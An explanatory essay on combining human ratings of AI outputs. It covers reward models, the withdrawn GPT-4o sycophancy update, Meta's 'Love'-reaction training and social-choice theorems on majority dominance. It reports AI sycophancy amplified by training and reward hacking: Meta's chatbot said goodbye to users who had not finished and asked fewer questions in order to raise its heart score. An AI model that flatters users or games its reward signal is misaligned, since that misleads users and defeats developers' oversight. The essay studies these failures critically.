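# Combining human judgments of AI outputs without letting an enthusiastic majority dominate

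## How human judgments of AI outputs are collected, and how one group comes to dominate them

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns from a very large body of writing to predict text. This training makes it fluent and gives it a lot of information, but does not settle which of two fluent answers a person would prefer. So developers show outputs to people, record their judgments, and train the model further to produce more of what those people preferred. They also use these judgments to decide whether a new version is better than the old one.

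A rater is anyone who judges an AI output, whether a paid annotator, a volunteer, or an ordinary user who presses a button under a reply. Raters often disagree, so the developer needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's judgments into one score, ranking or training signal. The simplest rule is a majority vote, and averaging is closely related. Bridging, familiar from community fact-checking on social media, ranks an item by the support it gets from raters who usually disagree with one another. Reputation weighting gives some raters more influence based on their record, credentials or agreement with other raters. Peer prediction scores or pays raters by how their reports relate to those of other raters, so it needs no answer key.

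These rules differ in how easily someone can manipulate them and in how they treat a minority that knows something the majority does not. Both problems begin before any rule is applied, with who gives the judgments and in what form.

### Forms of feedback

Paid annotators mostly compare two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Some annotators read a finished conversation and judged its last response. Others chatted with the character and ranked two responses at each turn by how engaging they were. Annotators also answered fixed questions, such as whether a response was a needless refusal, and rewrote poor responses. Meta then filtered the pairs by differences in length and number of emojis, so that training would not simply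 reward replies that were long or full of emojis.

In a rating, a person grades a response on a scale, for example from one to five. A rating carries more information than a choice between two responses, but people use scales differently, so one rater's four can be another's three.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect judgments from people using the product for their own purposes, who are the people the developer wants to serve. These judgments cost almost nothing to collect, but clicking is optional and users rarely do it. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) followed 372 software developers who used a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks. About 200 of roughly 36,000 conversation turns, or 0.6 percent, received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

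What users do next can also indicate approval, such as whether they continue the conversation or how they word their next message. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the mood of the developers' messages, which gave a signal on about 8 percent of turns, 7 percent negative and 1 percent positive. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), a study of two public collections of chatbot conversations, likewise found that positive feedback is rare and that negative feedback is frequent in later turns. People correct a chatbot when they need a better answer but tend to move on when the answer is good.

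### From judgments to training

People can't judge every response that a model writes during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, on the judgments they have collected. The reward model then scores new responses in the raters' place.

For pairwise choices the usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. The reward model gives each response a score r, and a formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

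P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two outputs have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater chooses either one is 50 percent. A one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring output to 73 percent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, so where raters disagree, the scores reflect how often they chose each output.

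Users give thumbs or emoji reactions to one response at a time, so the reward model estimates the probability that a response will get that reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) took a public set of paired choices, kept one response from each pair at random and labeled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single labels was only 3 percent less accurate at picking the response people preferred than one trained on the pairs, and the gap shrank as the amount of data grew.

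OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the loop in which the reward model's scores are then used to train the main model. The model writes responses to a prompt, the developer's reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. Developers usually combine several signals, such as correctness, safety and user approval, and give each a weight, so changing the weights changes how the model behaves.

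This loop can enlarge a small bias among raters. The standard example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm what the user believes or wants even when that conflicts with fact or sound judgment. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces the effect in two stages. If raters lean toward responses that accept the user's premise, the reward model learns to score agreement more highly. Training against that reward model then increases sycophancy if sycophantic responses are over-represented among the trained model's top-scoring responses.

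Training on responses chosen by a biased reward model can amplify the bias quickly. As an extreme case, suppose one response in five flatters the user and the reward model always scores flattery highest. The developer has the language model write four responses to each prompt and trains it on the highest-scoring one. In the first round, 59 percent of the training examples will flatter the user (1 − 0.8⁴), up from 20 percent of the original responses. Real reward models have weaker biases, but developers also run many rounds.

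### Three routes to dominance

A camp is a group of raters who tend to agree with one another and to disagree with another group. If 150 raters are split into a camp of 100 and a camp of 50, and everyone casts one vote, the larger camp wins because it has more members.

A group can also dominate by rating more often. If each member of the small camp rates four times as many outputs as each member of the large camp, the small camp supplies 200 ratings and the large camp 100. A rule that counts ratings will then favor the small camp, even though it contains only a third of the people. Gaps of this size are common. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites feedback rates of 0.5 to 5 percent for language models in public use, with ratios of 10:1 to 30:1 between different kinds of conversation. Developers can partly correct for this. When Meta prepared training data for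 its characters, it capped each character at 3 percent of the conversations so that the fans of a few characters could not determine how all of them behaved.

The third way a group can dominate is by having stronger preferences. Suppose two thirds of raters give response X a 4 out of 5 and response Y a 3, while the other third give X a 1 and Y a 5. Most raters prefer X, yet Y has the higher average, 3.7 against 3.0. Intensity can also affect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, even though they have no scale, because people with strong feelings are more likely to click. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* simulates this by letting dissatisfied users respond up to ten times as often as satisfied ones. In the simulated data, 62.5 percent of interactions are satisfactory, but if the ratio were ten to one throughout, only 14 percent of the ratings would be thumbs-up.

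An enthusiastic majority here means a group that prevails by having more members, rating more often or feeling more strongly, though a group that prevails in either of the last two ways may be a minority of the people. Which of these ways are possible depends on the form of feedback. If a company pays every annotator for the same number of pairwise choices, nobody can gain influence by rating more often, and each choice counts once however strongly the rater feels, but the larger group still prevails. With thumbs buttons, a group can prevail in any of the three ways.

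### Minority taste and minority knowledge

The harm done when one group prevails depends on whether the others disagreed about taste or fact. A minority taste is a preference on a matter with no correct answer, such as liking short replies, disliking jokes, or wanting a different tone on a political subject. People whose tastes are overridden get a product that suits them less well, and they can complain that this is unfair. Minority knowledge is a judgment that is right about a fact most raters miss. If the majority overrides it, the model learns something false, which harms the majority too.

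A rater who misses an error has no reason to withhold approval. Nam and colleagues note that a user may be satisfied with a plausible but subtly incorrect answer, which they call a basic difficulty for any evaluation based on feedback. A thumbs-down from someone who dislikes the style also looks the same as one from someone who has spotted a mistake.

For example, suppose 15 of the 150 raters are specialists, 10 in the large camp and 5 in the small one, and all 150 judge three outputs.

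| Output | Large camp approves (of 100) | Small camp approves (of 50) | Specialists approve (of 15) | Total approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 10 | 100 of 150 (67%) |
| B | 60 | 30 | 9 | 90 of 150 (60%) |
| C | 90 | 45 | 0 | 135 of 150 (90%) |

Everyone in the large camp approves of Output A, and the other 50 raters reject it as a matter of taste, since no fact is at stake. Output B is approved by 60 percent of each camp and 60 percent of the specialists. Output C contains an error that only the specialists see, such as a wrong dose in an otherwise clear medical answer. The 15 specialists reject it, whichever camp they belong to, and the other 135 raters approve. Output C therefore has the highest approval of the three, at 90 percent in each camp, even though it is the only one that is factually wrong.

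### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. The two detailed accounts are OpenAI's own and *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

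OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of one candidate, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back daily. The update also added a reward signal built from ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considered this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

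Before a release, experienced staff also talk with the candidate model, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

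OpenAI had good scores and satisfied test users, but a few experts had unfavourable subjective impressions of the model. It launched the model because of the positive signals from users who had tried it, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot answered that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The restored version, from late March, was also somewhat sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose that version's gains in mathematics,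 science and coding.

OpenAI's early assessment is that several changes in the update, not thumbs data alone, may together have made the model more sycophantic. They included better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback likely amplified the shift because it sometimes favors agreeable responses. Memory made the effect worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it does so broadly. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave only one cause, too much focus on short-term feedback. The newspaper's account also gives a single cause, that the company had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. OpenAI has given no figures for how much each change contributed, so the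 thumbs data's share is unknown.

Each click concerned one person's own conversation, and people like to hear that they are right. The majority did not outvote a rival group. Nathan Lambert, in the newsletter Interconnects, suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answer. An expert who talks with a model for hours can notice a habit that looks like ordinary friendliness in any single exchange. The expert testers resemble the 15 specialists in that respect, although the testers reported unease and the specialists have identified an error. The numerical comparison did not include the testers' view, so it could carry weight only if a manager set the numbers aside.

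In response, OpenAI committed to explicitly approving model behavior before each launch and to blocking launches over issues such as unreliability or personality based on qualitative evidence, even when A/B tests look good. It also added sycophancy to its release evaluations, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an optional early test phase for users who want to give feedback before a release.

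### Meta's training on "Love" reactions

At Meta, Han and colleagues ran a more controlled version of the same thing, with a single user signal and a comparison group. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a message and add a heart, the "Love" reaction. The team chose hearts over thumbs-up because hearts correlated more strongly with users staying active. A ten-percentage-point higher share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8 percent higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5 percent for thumbs-up.

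About 0.1 percent of the chatbot's messages receive a heart. Hearts cluster in conversations where people bond with the AI, ask for recommendations or work on personal writing, and users often give them to end a chat warmly. The team built a training set of one million examples from this data, raising the share with hearts to 10 percent, and trained a reward model to predict hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in the rate of hearts.

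The team then trained three versions of a chatbot that were identical except for the weight on this signal. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, hearts rose by 9.7 percent with the 0.1 weight and by 28 percent with the 0.3 weight. Because hearts are rare, the 28 percent gain amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million prompts. The biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, which are similar to the conversations that the hearts had originally come from.

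The average helpfulness score fell by 4 percent in the moderate version and by 16 percent in the aggressive one, and the rate of safety violations rose from 11.4 percent to nearly 13 percent in both, though Han and colleagues describe helpfulness and safety as maintained. The model's tone became bubblier. Because hearts often come at the end of a conversation, the model also began to end conversations. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72 percent to 2.8 percent in the aggressive version, which sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had not finished. Both new versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the model raises its score through a surface feature that happens to go along with approval.

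Two other findings matter for minorities. The reward model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users seldom reward a refusal. It was also poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, so the team considered it useful only for tone and style. An error like the one in Output C would barely affect its scores. The few people who leave hearts also shape the model for everyone else, including people who use it for tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet.

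### How laboratories have treated user signals since

OpenAI still uses user feedback, but its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says that the company has "changed how we use feedback" and is working on measures of long-term usefulness, beyond whether users liked an answer in the moment. The company still tracks whether people return. For GPT-5, released the same month, OpenAI reports in the model's system card (its published safety documentation) that it scored responses for sycophancy on conversations typical of real use and used the score in training. This offsets the effect of user approval without changing the approval signal itself. Commercial pressure also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal memo in October 2025 set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year.

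Data from Anthropic's chatbot Claude suggest that the problem is not limited to one company. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up at above the baseline rate to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their picture of reality, and likewise to those that could replace their value judgments or take over their decisions. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, people who choose to rate are an unusual sample, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Still, approval would probably have been below the baseline if users had noticed and disliked this kind of exchange.

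Meta's later report is the most explicit. Nie and colleagues tried reward models that predicted thumbs-up clicks and continued conversations, and concluded that such models are unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. They give several reasons:

- Users often skip the thumb when the model asks a clarifying question and click on the final answer, so the reward model learns to prefer wordy answers to questions.
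- Thumbs-up clicks gather at the end of conversations, where pleasantries and flattery are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative clicks varies so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a reward model can score well by recognizing the use and ignoring the quality.
- The reward models react to how satisfied the user already seemed in earlier turns.

Meta now uses these signals in a smaller role, as extra scores when it selects responses for a training set. The main reward comes from trained annotators' pairwise choices. Meta still aims for engagement, which it measures in live tests.

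Using annotators instead of users narrows the second and third routes to dominance, but it does not settle how to combine the judgments of annotators who disagree. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair and trained a reward model only on pairs where all three agreed. This brought no clear benefit. On a test set of unanimous pairs, the model was right 70.9 percent of the time, against 71.0 percent for one trained on a single annotator's label picked at random. They add that their subject, engagement, is a matter of taste, and that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement.

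Requiring stricter agreement makes things worse when few raters can see an error. If three of the 150 raters are drawn at random and shown Output C, all three will approve it 73 percent of the time and all three will reject it less than once in a thousand draws. The other panels are split, and requiring unanimity discards them, including nearly every panel that had a specialist on it.

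## Majority voting and averaging: what they guarantee and where they fail

A developer whose raters disagree can count votes, average scores, or fit a statistical model to all the judgments. These methods can pick different winners from the same judgments, although people loosely describe all three as going with the majority.

A majority vote between two outputs picks the one that more than half of the raters prefer. If raters judge one output at a time, a majority vote accepts it when more than half approve. A mean rating also depends on the size of each score, which is how Y beat X in the earlier example. If raters can only approve (1) or reject (0), the mean is the share who approve.

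If 100 of 150 raters choose one response over another, a Bradley–Terry fit puts their scores 0.69 apart, which corresponds to a 67 percent probability that a rater chooses the first response. A majority vote records only which response won. With two responses, both methods always give the same order, but with three or more they may not.

In the running example, all three outputs pass a majority vote, so the vote doesn't show which is best. Averaging ranks them C (0.90), A (0.67), B (0.60), and a Bradley–Terry fit gives the same order. If raters chose between pairs and tossed a coin whenever they approved of both outputs or neither, C would win 62 percent of the choices against A and 65 percent against B, and A would win 53 percent against B. Both methods therefore put C, the medical answer with the wrong dose, first, and rank A, which one camp rejects entirely, above B, which both camps like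 equally.

### The case for majority rule

Social choice theory studies how a group can combine its members' preferences into one decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* names Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda as two 18th-century pioneers of the field. Condorcet gave the best-known defense of majority voting, and Borda proposed a rival voting rule that also describes what a reward model does.

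The simplest defense is newer. In 1952 Kenneth May proved what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a characterization theorem, a result that finds the conditions only one rule can meet. Suppose raters choose between two outputs and the rule must always declare a winner or a tie. May asked for three things:

- Anonymity: if two raters swap ballots, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if the two outputs swap names, the result swaps with them.
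- Positive responsiveness: if an output is tied or ahead and one rater switches to it, that output wins.

When raters choose between two outputs, majority vote is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness. Anonymity means the rule can use only the number of raters who chose each output. Neutrality means the rule can't favor either output, so equal numbers must give a tie. Positive responsiveness means that one extra vote breaks the tie, and further votes for the leader can't undo its lead.

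May's theorem helps show which conditions other rules don't meet. Reputation weighting and bridging both deliberately give up anonymity, since their results depend on which raters approve as well as how many. But the theorem covers only two options, doesn't account for how strongly anyone feels, and doesn't show whether the winner is correct.

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 describes how likely a majority is to be correct. Suppose one of two answers is right, each rater picks it with the same probability, and the raters' errors are independent. If each rater is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75 percent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. As the group grows, the figure approaches 100 percent. But if each rater is right less than half the time, larger groups do worse. At 40 percent, a majority of 101 is right about 2 percent of the time, so a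 developer would do better to ask one person.

Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* identifies the existence of an objectively correct answer as the main metaphysical assumption behind such results. The theorem can therefore support a majority's verdict on a drug dose, but not on whether replies should contain jokes. To justify majority rule on matters of taste, a developer needs an argument like May's, which is about treating people equally.

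### Raters who share a blind spot

Independence fails when something misleads many raters at once. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that Condorcet's model requires the truth to be the latest common cause of all the votes. Jurors' votes usually have a later common cause, which is the evidence they have all seen. Raters of AI outputs are in the same position because they all read the same text. A fluent text with a subtle error will mislead most of them in the same way.

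Suppose that nine in ten answers are straightforward and each rater judges these correctly 70 percent of the time, while the rest each contain an error that only one rater in ten notices. Over all the answers, each rater is right 64 percent of the time. A majority vote of 101 raters is right about 90 percent of the time, and adding raters won't raise that figure, because the majority already gets nearly all the straightforward answers right and almost none of the others. If raters with the same 64 percent accuracy made independent errors, the majority would be right more than 99 percent of the time.

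Output C is one of those others. A single randomly drawn rater rejects it 10 percent of the time, a panel of three rejects it by majority less than 3 percent of the time, and a majority vote of all 150 raters always approves it. Competence is below one half on this question, so enlarging the group makes the verdict worse. A developer can measure the raters' average competence on test questions, but that average would not reveal this problem.

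Training makes raters more competent but can make them less independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in a working paper also titled *Jury Theorems*, argue that competence and independence are in fundamental tension. For example, raters who all follow a guideline to check whether a reply answers the question will each judge better, but if the guideline doesn't mention doses, they may all neglect doses, and their agreement will look like reliability.

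### What a reward model does with pooled choices

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that a standard reward model trained on the pooled choices of many raters ranks responses by Borda count. A response's Borda count is the number of pairwise choices it wins across all raters and rival responses.

Suppose 60 raters rank three responses X, Y, Z, and 40 rank them Y, Z, X. Every rater judges every pair.

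| Pair | Raters' choices | Prediction of the Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 60% | 42% |
| X over Z | 60% | 78% |
| Y over Z | 100% | 82% |

X wins 60 choices against Y and 60 against Z, for a Borda count of 120. Y wins 40 against X and 100 against Z, for a count of 140. Z gets 40. So Y comes first, although 60 percent of the raters prefer X to Y. The fitted reward model also predicts that most raters would choose Y over X.

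Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain why with a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. If Y has won 140 choices and the current scores predict only 130, raising Y's score improves the fit. Training therefore stops only when each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins. A response with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so the order of the scores must match the order of the win totals. In the table, the predictions for X add up to 120 wins per 100 raters, which matches its actual total, even though neither individual prediction is accurate.

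The result holds exactly only when the data is unlimited, the model can give every response its own score, and the pairs are evenly sampled. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) restates the theorem for leaderboards of AI models and warns that the two rankings may differ if some pairs receive more comparisons than others.

There is a case for Borda's rule here, because Y is nobody's last choice, while X is the last choice of 40 people. Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favoring widely acceptable responses, which pushes polarizing ones down. The usual complaint is that it rewards bland responses over distinctive ones. In this example, a plain vote would have picked X, the majority's favorite, but the reward model favors Y, which protects the smaller camp.

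But that protection depends on Z. If the developer removes Z from the comparison, X beats Y by 60 to 40 and the reward model ranks X first, even though nobody has changed their mind about X or Y. If the developer keeps Z and draws pairs at random from the language model's responses, Y comes first only when Z makes up more than a fifth of those responses. So the outcome of a dispute between two camps of raters can depend on how often the model happens to write a third response that is neither camp's first choice.

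Near-duplicates cause the same problem, and a language model can easily produce many paraphrases of one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others, so that ten paraphrases of Z count roughly as one. The developer then has to decide how similar two responses must be to count as the same.

Pairwise choices also don't measure how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers have high incomes and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but badly harms the few who need the money. This happens because a mildly bored user's choice counts as much as that of someone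 who can't afford college without the grant. Surveying more people wouldn't reveal the difference if each person makes only one comparison. As Halpern and colleagues point out, the result would be 50–50 whether everyone is indifferent between two responses or the population is evenly split between passionate camps. Under some structural assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to distinguish these cases.

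### Axioms for reward learning, and the replies

An axiom in social choice theory is a property that a reasonable rule should have. Researchers have tested reward learning mainly against two axioms. Pareto optimality, or unanimity, requires that if every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred one gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's preferences on all pairs form a single ranking, the rule returns that ranking. In the example, the majority prefers X to Y, X to Z and Y to Z, which gives the ranking X, Y, Z. The reward model returns Y, X, Z, so it fails pairwise majority consistency.

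The Bradley–Terry fit satisfies the first axiom, that a response every rater prefers should score higher, as long as each response can have its own score. Real reward models compute scores from features of the text, so changing one score changes others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues studied the simplest version, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024). They proved that the Bradley–Terry fit, and a wide family of related methods, can then violate both axioms. In some cases, every rater prefers one response and the model scores the other higher.

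Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, offer an explanation for how a model can get a preference backwards even when every rater shares it. They compare the model's capacity to a finite budget. When raters disagree about some large differences between responses, extreme scores on those differences would incur a heavy penalty, which limits how large the model's weights can grow. The limited weights go to the differences that appear most often or are largest. A small difference on which everyone agrees contributes little to the total penalty, so the model may get it backwards. For instance, if raters constantly disagree about tone, the model could in principle learn to lower scores for a slight gain in clarity that all of them want.

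Unanimity can still fail with a more flexible model. Hollender and Kraiczy show this for polynomial scores of any fixed degree and for simple neural networks of any fixed width from two units up, within suitable limits on their weights. Changing the data works better. A weighted-sum model respects unanimity, under some further assumptions, when the training comparisons are equally large and point evenly in all directions in feature space, though it can still fail majority consistency. Ge and colleagues instead designed a rule that satisfies both axioms. It ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, but never overrules a unanimous preference.

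Mathematicians constructed all of these failures as worst cases, and nobody has reported how often they occur in commercial reward models. Halpern and colleagues note that the fixed-feature model is a simplification, because developers often train the features along with the score. They also note that perfect unanimity is rare in practice. They study it because it is the strongest possible agreement, and some rules can still fail to follow it.

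Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, defend current practice more directly. They ask why reward learning works so well if it breaks basic axioms, and answer that developers seldom ask more than one person about the same pair of responses, so each pair has a single verdict, 1 or 0. They prove that under this condition the fitted scores agree with pairwise majorities, and that any response that beats every other one (a Condorcet winner) gets the top score.

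The proof is sound, but here the "majority" on each pair is one person. In the example with 60 and 40 raters, suppose a different rater, drawn at random, judges each pair. Y then beats both rivals 40 percent of the time, and X, the choice of most raters, does so only 36 percent of the time. In the remaining 24 percent, the three verdicts form a cycle, with X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. The fit follows the labels, but the labels usually don't put the majority's choice first. A reward model also learns from many similar prompts at once, so the split among raters is likely to reappear when it combines them. Xiao and colleagues call the good behavior "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of hiring a second labeler.

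For developers who collect several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend taking a majority vote on each pair before training. The reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. X wins two contests, Y wins one and Z none, so X comes first. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects already do this, treating the minority's votes as noise. Whether developers take this vote therefore determines whether the system ranks the majority's favorite or the compromise first, even though the step looks like purely technical data cleaning. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) point out more generally that training objectives act as voting rules even when their designers mean to stay neutral.

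Sometimes there is no consistent majority ranking. If a third of raters rank three responses X, Y, Z, a third Y, Z, X and a third Z, X, Y, then two thirds prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z and two thirds prefer Z to X. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, found that giving a reward model more detailed information about responses can expose more cycles that it cannot fit, because the model then distinguishes responses it would otherwise treat as similar. On three collections of real preferences, covering jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

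One alternative to using a single score is Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that raters prefer at least half the time when comparing them with any rival model's. When one response beats all others by majority, as X does in the first example, the method always chooses it. When majority preferences form a circle, it spreads its answers over several responses. Halpern and colleagues report that this method has the best possible worst-case guarantee for the raters' average satisfaction when each rater makes one comparison, and that the standard fit can do worse. But it follows majorities even more closely than the standard fit does, and in the first example it gives 40 percent of the raters their last choice.

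### Minorities in the experiments of 2026

Proofs show that majority voting and averaging can fail, and two experiments from 2026 measured such failures in simulations. In the first, *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred concise answers of 20 to 35 words, another detailed answers of 60 to 90 words, and the third technical, formal answers of 40 to 60 words. The raters followed their group's preference 80 to 85 percent of the time and produced 971 comparisons on 20 prompts.

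The team trained one reward model on all the comparisons, then sorted the data into three clusters of similar preferences and trained a separate model on each. They tested both approaches on raters whose judgments they had held back.

| Group | One shared reward model | Separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| "Majority" | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| First "minority" | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Second "minority" | 40.3% | 73.1% |
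| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |

The figures are the share of choices the model predicted correctly. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups shrank from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points, and accuracy rose for every group.

The simulation by Gopinadh and colleagues mainly demonstrates that a single score cannot serve three incompatible tastes, and that it may favor one group even when all are equally large. They conclude that majority preferences dominate a shared reward model, but each group had the same number of raters, so none was a majority. The shared model was also right only 46.9 percent of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. The 6.3-point narrowing of the gap is weaker evidence than the gain in accuracy, because the test set was a quarter of the raters, or about 240 comparisons, and a change of that size could easily be chance. Gopinadh and colleagues describe the study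 as diagnostic and leave tests on real preference data to future work.

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, varied how much data each group of simulated users contributed. The groups wanted simulated robots to do different things, such as run fast or stand still, but all wanted them to stay out of dangerous areas. In the unbalanced version, one group supplied ten times as much data as the others.

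The reward model trained on this mixture scored safe behavior above unsafe behavior, as all the users wanted. Where users disagreed, it inflated the scores of whatever the dominant group liked. Lin and Brown had robots learn new tasks with this reward model as the main guide. The robots stayed safe on all the tasks but did well only on those that suited the dominant preference.

They also proved a threshold above which one group's ranking becomes the overall ranking. The threshold depends on how many options there are and on how many the group places between any two that are in dispute. In the example with X, Y and Z, it is two thirds. When the larger camp makes up 60 percent of raters, Y wins even though that camp prefers X. At 70 percent, X has a Borda count of 140 against 130 for Y, and the reward model reproduces the larger camp's ranking exactly, so the other 30 raters have no effect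 on the order.

The safety result is encouraging, but it assumes that every user recognizes danger and prefers to avoid it. When Lin and Brown flipped some of the labels at random, safety got worse. The assumption is much further from true for Output C, since 135 of the 150 raters see nothing wrong with it. Although pooling preserves what everyone knows, it does not protect what only a few raters know.

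Some evidence also comes from human raters. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, cites studies in which models predicted the majority's judgments well but systematically mispredicted those of minority annotators. It adds that the losses accumulate, so someone with unusual preferences about formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong for them in all three respects.

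### Capping ratings and balancing the sample

Developers can keep using averages and still prevent people from dominating by rating more often. They can cap how many ratings each person contributes, or average each person's ratings before averaging across people. In the earlier case, where 50 people supplied 200 ratings and 100 people supplied 100, a cap of one rating each reduces the smaller camp to 50 ratings, so the larger camp wins. The cap restores majority rule but gives minorities no added protection. It can even reduce the influence of minority knowledge if the heaviest raters are specialists working through their own field. It also works only if each account belongs to a different person.

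Balancing the sample closes the first route to dominance by preventing a camp from prevailing because it has more members. The developer recruits equal numbers from each camp or gives each camp the same total weight. Lin and Brown's results support this for disputed preferences. When the data went from balanced to the tenfold imbalance, the performance of robots trained with the pooled reward model fell by at least 0.1, on a scale where 1 is the score of a method that knows the true safety rule. But balance only gives each camp an equal say in a common output, and that output may suit none of them. Gopinadh and colleagues started with three balanced groups, and the shared model still served two of them badly.

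Neither repair stops a majority from dominating through stronger feelings, the third route. Pairwise choices do, but they also discard the difference between mild boredom and real need in the Pell Grant example.

Balancing also requires the developer to decide which groups to balance. In the running example that decision changes the ranking:

| Output | Plain average | Two camps weighted equally | Specialists and others weighted equally |
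|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Weighting the camps equally moves B above A, as the smaller camp would want, but C stays on top because both camps approve of it equally. The cap doesn't affect C either, because each rater has judged it only once. Giving the specialists as a group the same weight as all other raters combined does put C last. To do this, the developer must know who the 15 specialists are and count each of them nine times as heavily as any other rater, on questions of tone as well as dose.

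## How plain votes on AI outputs can be manipulated

An aggregation rule works on what raters report, so even a single rater may get a result they prefer by misreporting, which is giving a judgment they don't hold. Several accounts can also manipulate the result through coordinated rating, in which they follow a common plan, whether they belong to one person or many.

### When exaggeration pays

Suppose five raters each name the ideal length of a reply, and the developer trains the model to aim for the mean. Their honest answers are 50, 60, 70, 80 and 140 words, so the mean is 80. If the fifth rater asks for 440 words instead, the mean rises to 140, the length that rater wanted. The median, or middle answer, is 70 words whether the fifth rater asks for 140 or 440. That rater can change the median only by asking for fewer than 70 words, which moves it further from 140.

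A rule is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the others report. When raters report their ideal output length and prefer lengths closer to it, the median is strategyproof and the mean is not. A majority vote between two outputs is also strategyproof, because a rater who votes for the output they like less can only help it win.

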